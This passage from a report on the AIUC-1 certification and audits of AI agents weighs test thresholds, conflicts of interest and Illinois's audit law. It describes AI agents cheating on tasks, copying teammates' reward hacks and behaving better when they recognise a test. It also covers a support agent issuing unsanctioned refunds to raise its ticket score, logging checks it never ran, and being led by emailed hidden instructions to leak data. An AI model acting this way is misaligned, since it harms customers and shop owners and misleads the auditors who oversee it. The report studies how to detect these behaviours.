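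The limit on failures also has to be one that a test can show an agent meets. A tester who sees no failures in 300 independent runs can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs. If the limit for cheating were 5%, Gray Swan's interval for Claude Opus 5.5 would leave it unclear whether the model had passed.

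Test conditions can matter more than the number of runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated when the cheat they saw had been accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

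An agent tested with an empty memory could therefore pass and then behave differently in a shop whose old tickets are full of unjustified refunds. Vaid's experiments used teams of agents, and a single support agent may be less susceptible, but a certifier should still include a realistic history in its tests.

Vendors should not set their own pass marks, because an easy threshold would help them sell. AIUC knows the tests best and may eventually learn from claims data which failures cost most, but it also gains when more vendors qualify. Buyers know what a failure would cost them, but small ones can't design a test. An independent committee that includes buyers could sensibly set a public minimum, while AIUC publishes each agent's actual rates and buyers with more at stake demand better results. The committee should also include people whose data the agent handles, because they bear some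 of the harm and never see the contract.

### Objections to AIUC-1 and the replies

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Vendors also choose their own auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business, so a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one.

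The usual reply is that insurance gives the certifier a reason to be strict, because an insurer that approves dangerous agents must pay for the damage, but this is persuasive only for losses the insurer bears. The same limit applies to the argument in Neely (2026), *AIUC $40m*, that an underwriter who puts a price on failures can discipline firms faster than a framework document. If insurers at Lloyd's pay most claims, AIUC risks mainly its reputation and its relationship with them. Auditors who pay no claims have even less at stake, and insurers have no financial reason to be strict about losses they exclude. Neely therefore advises buyers to ask what the underwriter excluded. Separating the testing from the sale of insurance would be a stronger safeguard.

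Another objection is that an agent may recognise a test and behave better during it, a possibility that the six national cybersecurity agencies raised in May. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and AIUC's quarterly updates should make tests harder to memorise. Neither measure prevents a model from detecting that a situation looks artificial. The best available check is to compare test results with production logs, which AIUC-1 auditors already review, and investigate any large difference.

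Buyers may also object to another certificate to compare. The joint offering with the AICPA helps because a vendor can combine AIUC-1 with the SOC 2 report that many of its customers already want. One test can also serve several frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map their test for leaked personal data to seven, though an assessor for any of them might still want different evidence. The extra certificate is probably worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but less so for one that drafts product descriptions.

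### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). AIUC-1 certification is voluntary and open to any vendor that wants its agent certified.

The two kinds of audit could complement each other. An audit of the company behind the support agent's model would not normally cover one shop's refund policy or ticket score. An AIUC-1 test of the finished agent would not show whether that company contains its models safely during development, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Developers can't opt out of the Illinois audit, but a vendor with a poor agent can choose not to apply for AIUC-1. The Illinois audits may share the weakness of other yearly audits,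 and they will have a similar conflict of interest if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

### The support agent under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is strongest against data leaks caused by injected instructions. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its technical tests cover data leakage and unsafe tool calls. Its requirement to limit data collection also gives the auditor a reason to ask why an agent needs access to every customer's account. The tester should send hidden instructions by email, as the attacker would. If the shop later gives the agent wider access than the certified version had, it can no longer rely much on the test result.

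The standard also gives an auditor a reason to look for the unsanctioned refunds, because they fall outside the agent's intended scope. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, lists following business policies among the things such agents do. But the vendor would probably test the agent against a sample policy, without scoring it on closed tickets as this shop does. The agent could pass without cheating, then start issuing the refunds once the shop introduced the score. The shop would have to repeat the test with its own policy and score, which the certificate does not require.

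To detect the false report, a tester can compare the agent's notes with its tool calls and count the checks it recorded but never ran. Asking the agent would not be enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The requirement on hallucinations covers false notes whether or not the agent meant to deceive.
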